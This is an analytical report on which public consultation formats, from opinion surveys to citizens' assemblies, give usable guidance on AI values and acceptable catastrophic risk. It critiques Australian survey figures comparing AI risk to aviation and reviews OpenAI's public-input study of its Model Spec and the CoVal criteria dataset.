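# Which Public Consultation Formats Give Usable Guidance on AI Values and Acceptable Risk

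## What the formats are and what usable guidance would look like

Public consultation means asking people outside an institution for their views before the institution decides something. Governments have long consulted the public on roads, hospitals, budgets and new technologies. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now consult the public about AI too. Both want to know how an AI system should behave and how much risk a society will accept in exchange for the technology's benefits. Consultation formats range from a short poll to a year of weekend meetings, and they produce very different kinds of answers.

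Two questions illustrate the differences. The first, about values, is whether a chatbot may use a person's past conversations without telling them. The second, about risk, is what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and for what benefit.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered US voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The sponsor has an interest in the result. It is a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants Americans to have a say in how AI develops (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*) and whom the AI industry made a top target during his failed run for Congress. Billionaires are also an easy alternative to reject, and the finding doesn't show whether voters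 would prefer the public to elected officials or specialist regulators. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they care about. The demand for a say therefore crosses party lines but may be weak, and it doesn't show what people would say if consulted.

### The formats

An opinion survey asks individuals fixed questions, which they answer alone. Guidelines for officials from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguish public opinion polls, which use a random sample and so can represent the population, from the many other surveys that accept any respondent and so cannot (OECD, 2022). Self-selection bias, which arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part, affects every format that anyone can join.

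A town hall is a meeting open to anyone, where attendees hear speakers and may comment or ask questions. The OECD recommends it for informing people and getting a first reaction to an idea, but warns that it "does not yield representative judgement". A public hearing is a formal session at which an official body takes statements before a decision, sometimes region by region. According to the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, hearings often accompany the drafting of a law and sometimes the drafting of its regulations. An open call for comments invites anyone to submit written views, on paper or online. It favours established organisations, since a good submission takes time and staff. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares formal public consultations on AI held by the United States, Colombia and Australia. The National Academies class hearings and comment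 periods as information exchange, a type that leaves little room for public influence.

The remaining formats are open only to invited participants, who get time to learn before they answer. A consensus conference is a small lay panel that studies a technology, questions experts it has helped choose, and writes a joint report. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery that learns, discusses and votes on recommendations over several days or weekends. A citizens' jury is a smaller version of this. A deliberative poll surveys a population sample before and after its members receive a balanced briefing, hold small-group discussions and question experts. It measures how their opinions change, and participants don't have to agree on a joint recommendation.

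| Format | Typical size | Selection | Duration | Information given | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Often 1,000 or more | Random sample, or anyone who responds | Minutes | Little beyond the question | Counts of individual opinions |
| Town hall | No fixed size | Open to all | Usually one meeting | Speakers' presentations | Comments and questions |
| Public hearing | No fixed size | Usually open to all | One session or a regional series | The proposal at issue | Statements on the record |
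| Open call for comments | No fixed size | Open to all | Often several weeks | A draft or a list of questions | Written submissions |
| Consensus conference | 16 | Lottery | 4 days over 2 weeks | Answers from an expert panel | Joint report |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | Stratified lottery | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Briefings and testimony | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | Stratified lottery | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Briefings, testimony and evidence that members request | Detailed recommendations, often with a minority report |
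| Deliberative poll | 226 | Random sample | 1.6 days | Balanced briefing and questions to experts | Individual survey answers, before and after |

The sizes and durations in the last four rows are averages from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, which draws on 289 cases up to 2019. Every case had the backing of a public authority, randomly selected participants, and at least one day of face-to-face discussion. The averages for assemblies come from only six cases, with 36 to 161 members each. Most deliberative polls are excluded because academics ran them as experiments.

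A consultation's name is a poor guide to its format. Česnulaitytė reclassified five processes named citizens' assemblies, three British and two Canadian, as juries because of their design. The National Academies also note that there is no agreed typology and that practices under one heading can vary greatly. Anyone reading about an "assembly" on AI should check how many days it lasted before drawing conclusions from the name.

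Much of the case for assemblies and juries rests on the stratified lottery. In the version that Česnulaitytė describes, organisers typically mail between 10,000 and 20,000 invitations to a random sample of the population. From the people who accept, they draw a group that matches the population on traits such as age and education. Unless the organisers also stratify on attitudes, the group may still overrepresent people who are already interested in AI or willing to spend weekends on public policy.

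### Values, trade-offs and limits

A consultation can elicit three things that are often confused: values, trade-offs and risk tolerances. A value is a statement of what matters. A trade-off is how much of one thing people would give up for another. A risk tolerance is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a person, company or society will accept for a given benefit.

In the chatbot example, "people should know what a machine remembers about them" is a value, and few participants in any format would reject it. A trade-off appears when remembering also helps the user. If the chatbot recalls from months ago that a user is allergic to penicillin, and mentions it when the user brings up a new prescription, participants have to weigh that help against the unease of being remembered and the nuisance of a notice in every chat. A risk tolerance would set a limit on failures, for instance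 by allowing stored details to reach the wrong person no more than once in ten million conversations.

For the catastrophe question, the values might include the survival of people now alive, the cures that AI could bring, and the claims of later generations. A trade-off would state how many years of delay in those cures people would accept to halve the chance of disaster. A limit needs a probability, a period, a size of harm and a benefit, so neither "very low" nor "one in a million" is enough on its own. A risk tolerance is a ceiling p\*(s, b) on the yearly probability of a harm of severity s in return for a benefit b. An activity passes if its estimated probability p is no higher than p\*. Estimating p is a job for technical specialists, but choosing p\* is at least partly a job for the public.

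Computing people's limits from the trade-offs they accept is unsafe. A person who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of some harm for a certain benefit has not agreed to a 1-in-100 chance for ten times the benefit. Many people trade up to a point and then refuse to trade at all, so organizers have to ask separately where that point is.

Trade-offs also deserve separate treatment for a political reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on government agencies' use of AI, argues that value-laden trade-offs need a democratic legitimacy that no technical system can supply. An AI system that settles them without human participation risks "values laundering", in which a moral choice passes for a neutral calculation. The paper adds that critics have said the same of scientific advice to governments. The concern also applies to AI developers, because a company that consults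 the public on values but lets its engineers decide how to weigh them against each other is still making the harder part of the decision itself.

A developer could leave the chatbot question to each user, through a setting or a consent notice. Individual consent is the standard approach to personal data, but *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that it works badly, because few people read the notices and a notice cannot cover later uses of the data, such as training a generative AI model. The paper proposes "consent assemblies", randomly selected groups that would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether to consent to a use of data and on what conditions. So far this is only a design, which the paper offers as a basis for later trials. People who would have chosen differently would also have to live with the group's decision. The catastrophe question cannot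 be left to individuals, because nobody can opt out of a disaster that reaches everyone. Any answer to it therefore applies to everyone, whoever gives it.

Different users need different kinds of guidance. Developers writing a behaviour specification, a published document on how their models should act (such as OpenAI's Model Spec), need rules that a model can apply to a particular conversation. For them, a trade-off worked through on concrete cases is more useful than a ranking of values. Developers writing a safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, need limits, which such frameworks mostly leave unstated. Legislators can make good use of values and rough trade-offs, because a statute may set a direction and delegate the detail to regulators. Regulators need a limit they can enforce and reasons they can defend when a company challenges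 it.

### Five tests of usable guidance

Rowe and Frewer complained in *Public Participation Methods* (2000) that the quality of participation methods, from the public hearing to the consensus conference, had generally received little empirical attention, and they offered a framework for evaluating them. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) set out eleven good-practice principles for deliberative processes, mostly about how to run a process well. The five tests below concern whether a decision-maker can use the results, and they apply to surveys and hearings as well as assemblies.

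1. The participants resemble the affected population. For a chatbot with users in many countries, that population is larger than any one electorate. For a catastrophe it includes people not yet born, whom no lottery can reach.
2. The participants faced the trade-off. Almost everyone would like to be told when a chatbot uses old conversations, and the answer becomes informative once they have seen what telling costs. A survey can pass this test if its wording includes the cost. An assembly can fail it if the briefing leaves the cost out.
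3. Another group would answer much the same. If a second panel, drawn and briefed in the same way, would have reached the opposite view, the first result was partly luck.
4. The answer is specific enough to settle a case. "AI should respect privacy" settles nothing. "The chatbot must say so whenever it draws on an earlier conversation, unless the user has switched the notice off" settles most of what a developer will meet.
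5. Someone is obliged to respond. The OECD principles call on the commissioning authority to commit publicly, in advance, to respond to recommendations or act on them. A response can be a reasoned refusal. It differs from uptake, which means a traceable effect on a decision, rule or product.

None of the eleven principles covers repeatability, the third test, though simple arithmetic suggests that one should. Suppose 60 per cent of a population favours some rule, and organisers pick a panel purely at random and have it vote without discussion. A panel of 16, the average size of a consensus conference, will fail to show a majority for the rule about 28 times in 100. A panel of 90 will fail about 3 times in 100. Matching the panel to the population may lower these figures a little. Discussion could raise or lower them, because a persuasive member or a one-sided expert can sway a small group.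 A larger panel helps, but the sure way to find out whether a result is repeatable is to run more than one panel.

It is harder to get specific guidance from a larger group. The OECD recommends at least four full days of meetings for informed recommendations, and it regards shorter processes as a source of considered but less detailed opinion. Meeting for four days is already a large undertaking with 34 people, and it is rare with a thousand.

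### What an assembly should decide

A process that passes all five tests can still be used for the wrong task. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides AI governance into four tasks and argues that assemblies suit two.

Stating values is the task most clearly suited to an assembly, and the essay includes in it deciding how much risk a society will bear in pursuit of what it values. This task calls for moral judgement about common purposes and isn't urgent, so the slowness of an assembly does no harm. Assemblies are least suited to diagnosing a technical incident. If a model has behaved dangerously, somebody has to find out why within hours or days, using specialist knowledge that a lay panel usually lacks. Sharing the details widely could itself create a hazard.

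Choosing an emergency response is harder to assign, because speed and legitimacy both matter. Xiyue would resolve the conflict by having an assembly help set the bounds of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. The last task, reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately, goes back to citizens, who can compare what officials did with the norms an assembly set earlier.

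The essay is short, its writer admits to liking assemblies, and its main example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. But the OECD, drawing on close to 300 cases, reaches a similar view of which issues suit deliberation. It finds that deliberative processes work well for dilemmas about values, complex problems that require trade-offs, and issues that outlast an electoral cycle. It considers them ill-suited to urgent decisions, late-stage problems with few options left, national security, and binary questions.

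Two of those exclusions, binary questions and national security, bear directly on AI. "May a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user?" is a binary question. An organiser would do better to ask under what conditions it may, which also gives the people writing a specification more to work with. National security is the more serious obstacle, since evidence about the most dangerous capabilities may be secret. Secrecy still leaves room for consultation, because a panel that sets a ceiling on the probability of mass death can understand the harm and the benefit without knowing how to make the weapon.

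The division is weakest at the review stage. Whether a company acted legitimately in an emergency depends partly on what it knew and what was technically possible at the time, and citizens on a review panel cannot establish those facts themselves. If the company is their only source, they will be judging its conduct on its own evidence. The panel therefore needs investigators who are independent of the company, and Xiyue does not say who they would be.

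## Surveys that ask how much AI risk is acceptable

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask a whole population how much risk of AI catastrophe it would accept. In the 2025 round of their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians about specific probabilities of disaster and specific benefits, which most opinion polls on AI leave out. Michael Noetel, a psychologist on the team, reported the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), an article that argues for stronger regulation.

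| What respondents considered | Cost or benefit on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems at least as safe as commercial aviation | None reported | 94% expect it |
| Cutting catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | Ten-year delay in advanced AI | 80% in favour |
| A much longer delay | Fifty years | Majority in favour |
| A 1% catastrophic risk | Climate change solved, lifespans 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |

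With 933 people, the random error on these percentages is about three points either way, but the error from bias in who answers may be larger. For the 2024 round, the team recruited 1,141 adults from a commercial online panel, set quotas for age, gender and state, and adjusted the results to the census. Neither the quotas nor the adjustment removes self-selection into the panel.

The last question in the table comes closest to asking for a risk tolerance, and the offer is generous for an individual. A 40-year-old with 43 years left to live would gain 20 years in return for a 1 per cent chance of immediate death, which reduces expected life by about five months. Half the respondents still turned it down. Some may care about humanity's survival beyond their own lifetimes, and others may doubt that the benefits would arrive. A regulator would respond very differently to those two reasons, but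 a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which one a respondent had.

A refusal at 1 per cent also doesn't show the highest risk a person would accept, which might be 0.1 per cent, one in a million, or none at all. To find that limit, a survey would have to give different probabilities to different random groups and see where support changes.

The delay questions measure how long people say they would wait for a lower risk. Someone who prefers a 0.5 per cent risk to a 5 per cent risk has not agreed to live with 0.5 per cent. The questions also leave unclear what people would give up during a ten-year delay. A respondent who pictures ten years without better chatbots will find the delay easy to accept, while one who pictures ten years without a cancer drug may not.

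### The claim that AI is 4,000 times too risky

The 94 per cent figure matters most to Noetel's argument because it quantifies what the public will tolerate. Noetel writes that commercial flights carry a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and kill about 150 people a year. AI's risk is at least 4,000 times higher by forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times higher by AI experts' estimates. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) repeats both multiples and compares AI to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

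The article doesn't show its calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which is about the same as five Dreamliners a day with about 330 people on each. The article also cites forecasts of a 2 to 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Those percentages match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's research director discusses the tournament in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

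The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction separately. The superforecasters among them had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Multiplying each probability by the deaths it would involve, in a world of 8 billion people, and dividing the total by 75 years gives the following expected deaths per year:

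| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2% | 12% |
| Chance by 2100 that AI kills everyone | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths, both added together | 46 million | 336 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 620,000 | 4.5 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | 4,100 | 30,000 |

Both multiples are so close to the published ones that the team very probably used these assumptions or similar ones. The sum has a small flaw in that it counts extinction twice, because the forecast that at least a tenth of humanity dies already includes extinction. Counting it once lowers the multiples to about 3,900 and 28,000. The forecasts are also from 2022, and newer expert ratings exist, for instance in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026).

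The choice of units matters far more than the overlap. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a yearly risk of dying from flying of about 1 in 3 million. If AI kills an average of 620,000 people a year out of 8 billion, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 13,000. That makes AI about 230 times as dangerous as flying for that passenger, rather than 4,000 times. One could also treat the development of AI as a single flight with all of humanity on board, which gives a ratio of 600,000 between a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 1 in 30 million risk of a flight.

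All three calculations are correct, but one counts deaths worldwide, one measures the danger to a single traveller, and one measures the chance that a single journey ends badly. Respondents who say AI should be as safe as aviation haven't specified which measure they mean, so a standard-setter applying their answer would have to choose.

Averaging over 75 years also hides the kind of risk involved. Air crashes happen often enough for regulators to count them, investigate them and fix the cause. An AI catastrophe of the size the tournament defined has never happened. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 98 per cent chance that none will happen before 2100, in which case the toll is zero every year. Otherwise hundreds of millions of people die, or everyone does. Noetel describes the daily crashes as a level of risk that Australians "currently face", which presents a small chance of catastrophe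 as a steady stream of deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but a society can rebuild after losing 600,000 people a year, and not after extinction. People who see that difference might well want a stricter limit for AI than for aviation.

Even at the lowest of the three ratios, AI risk is hundreds of times above the aviation standard. The qualitative claim therefore holds if the forecasts are roughly right and people meant their answer about aviation as a limit they would pay for.

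### Inferring limits and asking for them

Aviation is a natural benchmark because people already live with its dangers. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from the hazards a society has come to live with over time, an approach economists call revealed preference. For activities such as hunting, smoking, driving and commercial flight, Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and compared them with the benefit in dollars.

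Two of Starr's conclusions became famous. The first is that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. A global AI catastrophe would fall under the stricter, involuntary standard. The second is that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so ten times the benefit would justify about 1,000 times the risk. Starr's data came from hazards that societies survive, so they can't support extrapolation to a hazard that might end a society.

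The main objection to the method is that people can live with a hazard without accepting it. They may not have known about the danger, had an alternative, or had the political power to object. The results also depend on how the analyst measures risk and benefit, as Otway and Cohen showed in 1975 when they reworked Starr's figures. Applying the method to AI is harder still because it needs a historical record, and there is none for AI catastrophes.

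In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, how much risk was acceptable from 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, smoking, vaccination and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses. They rated risks or benefits, then stated how many times safer each activity would have to become to be acceptable, or how many times riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

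The 76 respondents in Eugene considered many of the existing risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that an established risk is an accepted one. They agreed with Starr that people should tolerate more risk from activities with larger benefits, and more from voluntary and familiar activities than from imposed and unfamiliar ones. Direct questioning also has weaknesses. The respondents did not have to pay for the extra safety, and 76 civic-minded people from one town are a weak basis for a national standard. Respondents who have never considered a question may also make up an answer on the spot, guided by what the questionnaire presents.

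The aviation question in SARA combines the two methods. It takes a risk level from an existing hazard, as Starr did, and asks people directly whether that level should apply to something new. The objections to both methods therefore apply to it.

### Small probabilities and the format of the answer

Any numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe will involve small probabilities, and people find these hard to tell apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman described a chemical plant to several groups of people. One group read that the chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, another 1 in 1 million, and another 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant as about equally risky, although the largest probability was a hundred times the smallest. Ratings followed the probabilities better when people were given detailed comparisons with the risk of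 car accidents.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger effect when it surveyed the public alongside its tournament. The median estimates from its sample of 912 college graduates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in X in "1 in X". The medians dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

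The same sample of people gave both AI estimates, yet the second is 600,000 times smaller than the first. By the aviation calculation, a 2 per cent chance of extinction averages 2.1 million deaths a year, about 14,000 times the toll from flying. A chance of 1 in 30 million averages fewer than four deaths a year, which would make AI about forty times safer than flying.

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which one caused the effect. The examples alone could have pulled people towards tiny numbers, much as a percentage scale pulls them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. In the discussion beneath *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own forecasters, who were more used to probabilities or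 had thought about the subject before. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still erase the 230-fold gap and shrink the 4,000-fold one to almost nothing.

These respondents were estimating how likely extinction is, whereas a risk tolerance is the highest likelihood a person would accept. But people have to express both on the same scale, so someone who rejects a 1 per cent risk in a survey may be rejecting what feels like the smallest number available. A survey could easily test this by splitting its sample across three versions of SARA's last question, one that says "1 per cent", one that says "1 in 100", and one that gives the expected number of deaths.

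### Wording and missing answers

People's answers depend on how a question describes the outcome, as well as on the numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22 per cent did. The SARA question about delay describes a benefit, a fall in risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent. If it began instead with the patients who would die during ten years without new medicines, support might well be lower than 80 per cent.

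The results of recent AI polls depend heavily on which answers respondents can choose from. An Australian campaign survey published by Minderoo (2026), a philanthropic foundation, offered minimal rules, strict rules and a balanced approach that protects people while allowing innovation. The balanced approach was the most popular. When the pollsters removed it, 69 per cent chose strict rules. SARA's results on regulation come from similar forced choices. Noetel reports that 72 per cent said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and that 74 per cent worry more about too little regulation than too much. Such figures show which way people lean when they have to pick a side, but many of these respondents would have picked something milder, so the figures don't show that seven in ten Australians want strict rules.

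Two Australian surveys gave very different answers within weeks to the simpler question of whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In March 2026, 64 per cent of respondents to a poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said they do, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), released in February, put the figure at 46 per cent. The campaign still described this as what most people say, so many of the others must have given a neutral answer or none. The 18-point gap between the surveys is larger than the 13-point rise that Lowy recorded between 2024 and November 2026.

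The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested whether 1,007 likely US voters' preferences about the oversight of advanced AI changed with the wording of the questions. A majority preferred safety measures to both an outright ban and a hands-off approach. But the test concerned types of policy, and a voter can consistently favour safety measures without having a view on whether those measures should limit the risk to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million.

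*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper attributes this partly to people's habit of avoiding reminders of death. Someone who ignores a campaign about extinction could still refuse a 1 per cent chance of it in a survey, so the weak response is not evidence that the public tolerates a high risk. The finding suggests that people have thought little about extinction before they answer, which would make format and wording more likely to affect their answers.

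### What general mood questions can tell a standard-setter

Most polls on AI measure general attitudes. A typical question, from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). Such questions are good for tracking change if the wording stays the same. In Lowy's polling, the share of people who think the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52 per cent in 2024 to 65 per cent in November 2026. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 people, 65 per cent held that belief, up eight points since 2023. Two pollsters asking different questions found movement in the same direction, which is decent evidence that opinion has become more negative and is useful to a legislator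 deciding whether to act at all.

A score on a seven-point scale gives a regulator little help in setting a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety rules, says that a risk tolerance should ideally give a percentage chance of a stated amount of harm, and the score can't be converted into one. A mood question also doesn't show which harm people had in mind. The main worries in the Safe AI Campaign survey were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. A Pew survey cited by Xinhua found that 76 per cent of Australians expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Many people who say that the risks outweigh the benefits are probably thinking of job losses, which a cap on the chance of mass death would not address.

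A survey question can name extinction and still not measure how likely respondents think it is. Roy Morgan found that 25 per cent of Australians believe AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, but someone could agree with that statement whether they put the chance at one in a million or one in two.

A deeper problem with every question about whether risks outweigh benefits is that the answer mixes a person's estimate of the danger (p) with their tolerance for it (p\*). Two people with the same tolerance will disagree if one of them thinks AI is more dangerous, and better information could change the answer without changing anybody's values. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 found that respondents see both risks and benefits, and asking people only which is greater hides how they weigh the two. SARA's question about a 1 per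 cent risk avoids the mixture by stating the probability, which is its main advantage over the polls.

### Asking about a particular use

Narrower questions are easier to answer well. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) surveyed Germans about using generative AI for legal advice and for mediating disputes. Respondents came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and education. They read a description and listed the risks and benefits they saw in each use. Then they rated on a five-point scale whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained the rating in their own words. The median respondent took 15 minutes.

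A regulator would want the written reasons most. A liability rule might satisfy people who object to AI legal advice because nobody is liable for mistakes, but an objection to machines giving legal advice at all would call for a different rule. Respondents supplied their own estimates of how often the AI errs, so the ratings still mix those estimates with their tolerance for error.

The same design would suit the chatbot question. Respondents could read about the user with the penicillin allergy, and about another user whose old conversation surfaces at an embarrassing moment, before saying when the chatbot should disclose its use of past chats. For the catastrophe question, researchers could keep SARA's stated probabilities and benefits and also ask for reasons. They could also vary the probability and the format at random, and repeat the questions after respondents have discussed them,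 as a deliberative poll does. Testing three probabilities in two formats would require six versions, and 933 respondents would leave about 155 for each, with a random error of plus or minus eight points. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between versions would take a few thousand people.

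## Studies that ask people to judge or propose rules for AI behaviour

Developers can rarely learn from polls how a chatbot should answer in a particular conversation. Two companies have sought that guidance in other ways. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked members of the public to judge possible answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the public to propose rules and then trained an experimental model on them.

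### How OpenAI compared public judgements with its Model Spec

OpenAI began with pilot studies of around 1,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives but informed some changes to the February 2025 edition. The announcement doesn't name the changes, so outsiders cannot tell what the participants contributed.

The study in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is better documented. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which the researchers chose because people could reasonably disagree about the best response. Every prompt came with four candidate answers. Three represented different opinions about how to respond, and the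 fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four, gave their reasons, and scored criteria for a good answer.

Participants never read the Spec. To find where they disagreed with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. Wherever the model's ranking differed from the participants', the Spec was a candidate for revision.

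OpenAI turned these differences into proposals by two routes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and reasons and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether the written reasons supported them. Only the researcher noticed that participants in one conversation wanted the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read the reasons of a million people. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept.

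People and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random guessing would score 50 per cent. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data before it applied the Spec, and OpenAI concedes that this probably influenced its rankings. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Running it that way would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

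### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, which spell out what a rule already meant. It also warned that the more authority a rule had, the less likely public input was to change it.

| Subject | What many participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Permission in line with the existing rule | Adopted as a clarification | Allowed, including content about a named politician or party |
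| Political content tailored to a person or group | More of it | Refused | Prohibited |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred | Barred by default |

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording on political content before and after the change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician, party or campaign. The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) uses almost the same words as the new text. This counts as uptake because anyone can trace a sentence in a published rule back to the consultation.

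The change is small, though. The clarification did not alter the ban on targeted political manipulation, which has the highest level of authority in the Spec. The clarification establishes, for example, that the model should write a persuasive speech in favour of one candidate when asked.

OpenAI adopted neither of the two proposals that would have changed the model's behaviour more. It refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. It postponed erotica, which it already intended to permit, until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions. According to a note in the October 2025 Spec, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first edition in May 2024, so on erotica the study repeated a request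 that OpenAI had already heard.

The same edition tells the model to respond to indirect expressions of suicidal intent and includes an example of the model criticising conversion therapy as unscientific. Both passages match themes from the study, but this doesn't show that the study led to either.

OpenAI reorganised the whole Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition groups its guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and drops much of the detailed advice on style. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.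 The red-line principles are unchanged, and the order of authority is fundamentally the same.

The clarification on political content has therefore probably survived in some form. But general similarity doesn't show whether a particular sentence was kept, and Mowshowitz also noticed that a good deal of text had been moved or reworded. If OpenAI marked in its changelog which rules came from public input, participants could follow their contributions from one edition to the next.

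Even a rule that survives may not describe what the models do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule that the study clarified. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind it or teach the wrong thing. OpenAI's own tests suggest compliance has improved over time.

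### Criteria that explain the rankings

A ranking shows which answer people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset of the reasons, drawn from the same group of about 1,000 participants. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that an answer might meet. They rated each one from −10 (the model should avoid it) to +10 (the model should do it), and could also write and rate their own. Language models then filtered out unclear, contradictory or irrelevant entries, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

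An average prompt has 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants. Nobody but the writer rated a written-in criterion. If all six supplied criteria survived the filter, about nine of the fifteen on each prompt therefore rest on one person's opinion. The scoring rule still gives these considerable weight. For each criterion that an answer meets, it earns the mean rating r multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters n:

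score = sum of (r × n^(1/4)) ÷ highest achievable sum

Because the fourth root of 17 is about 2, a criterion that 17 people rate at 5 on average counts about as much as one that a single person wrote and rated at 10.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict preferences among new answers. They recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. The test covered 140 of the prompts. For each one, people ranked the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

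People preferred the higher-scoring answer in just over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt into a single order, and the scores matched that order on about 75 per cent of pairs, or 2.3 out of 3. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement between individuals, which would explain the higher figure. A developer could use the criteria to predict what a group will prefer, but they predict any one user's preferences poorly.

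The newcomers' choices fitted the scores about as well as the returning participants' choices did. This is partial evidence that the results are repeatable, since people who had no hand in writing the criteria ranked answers much as the criteria predicted. It doesn't show that the newcomers would have written the same criteria.

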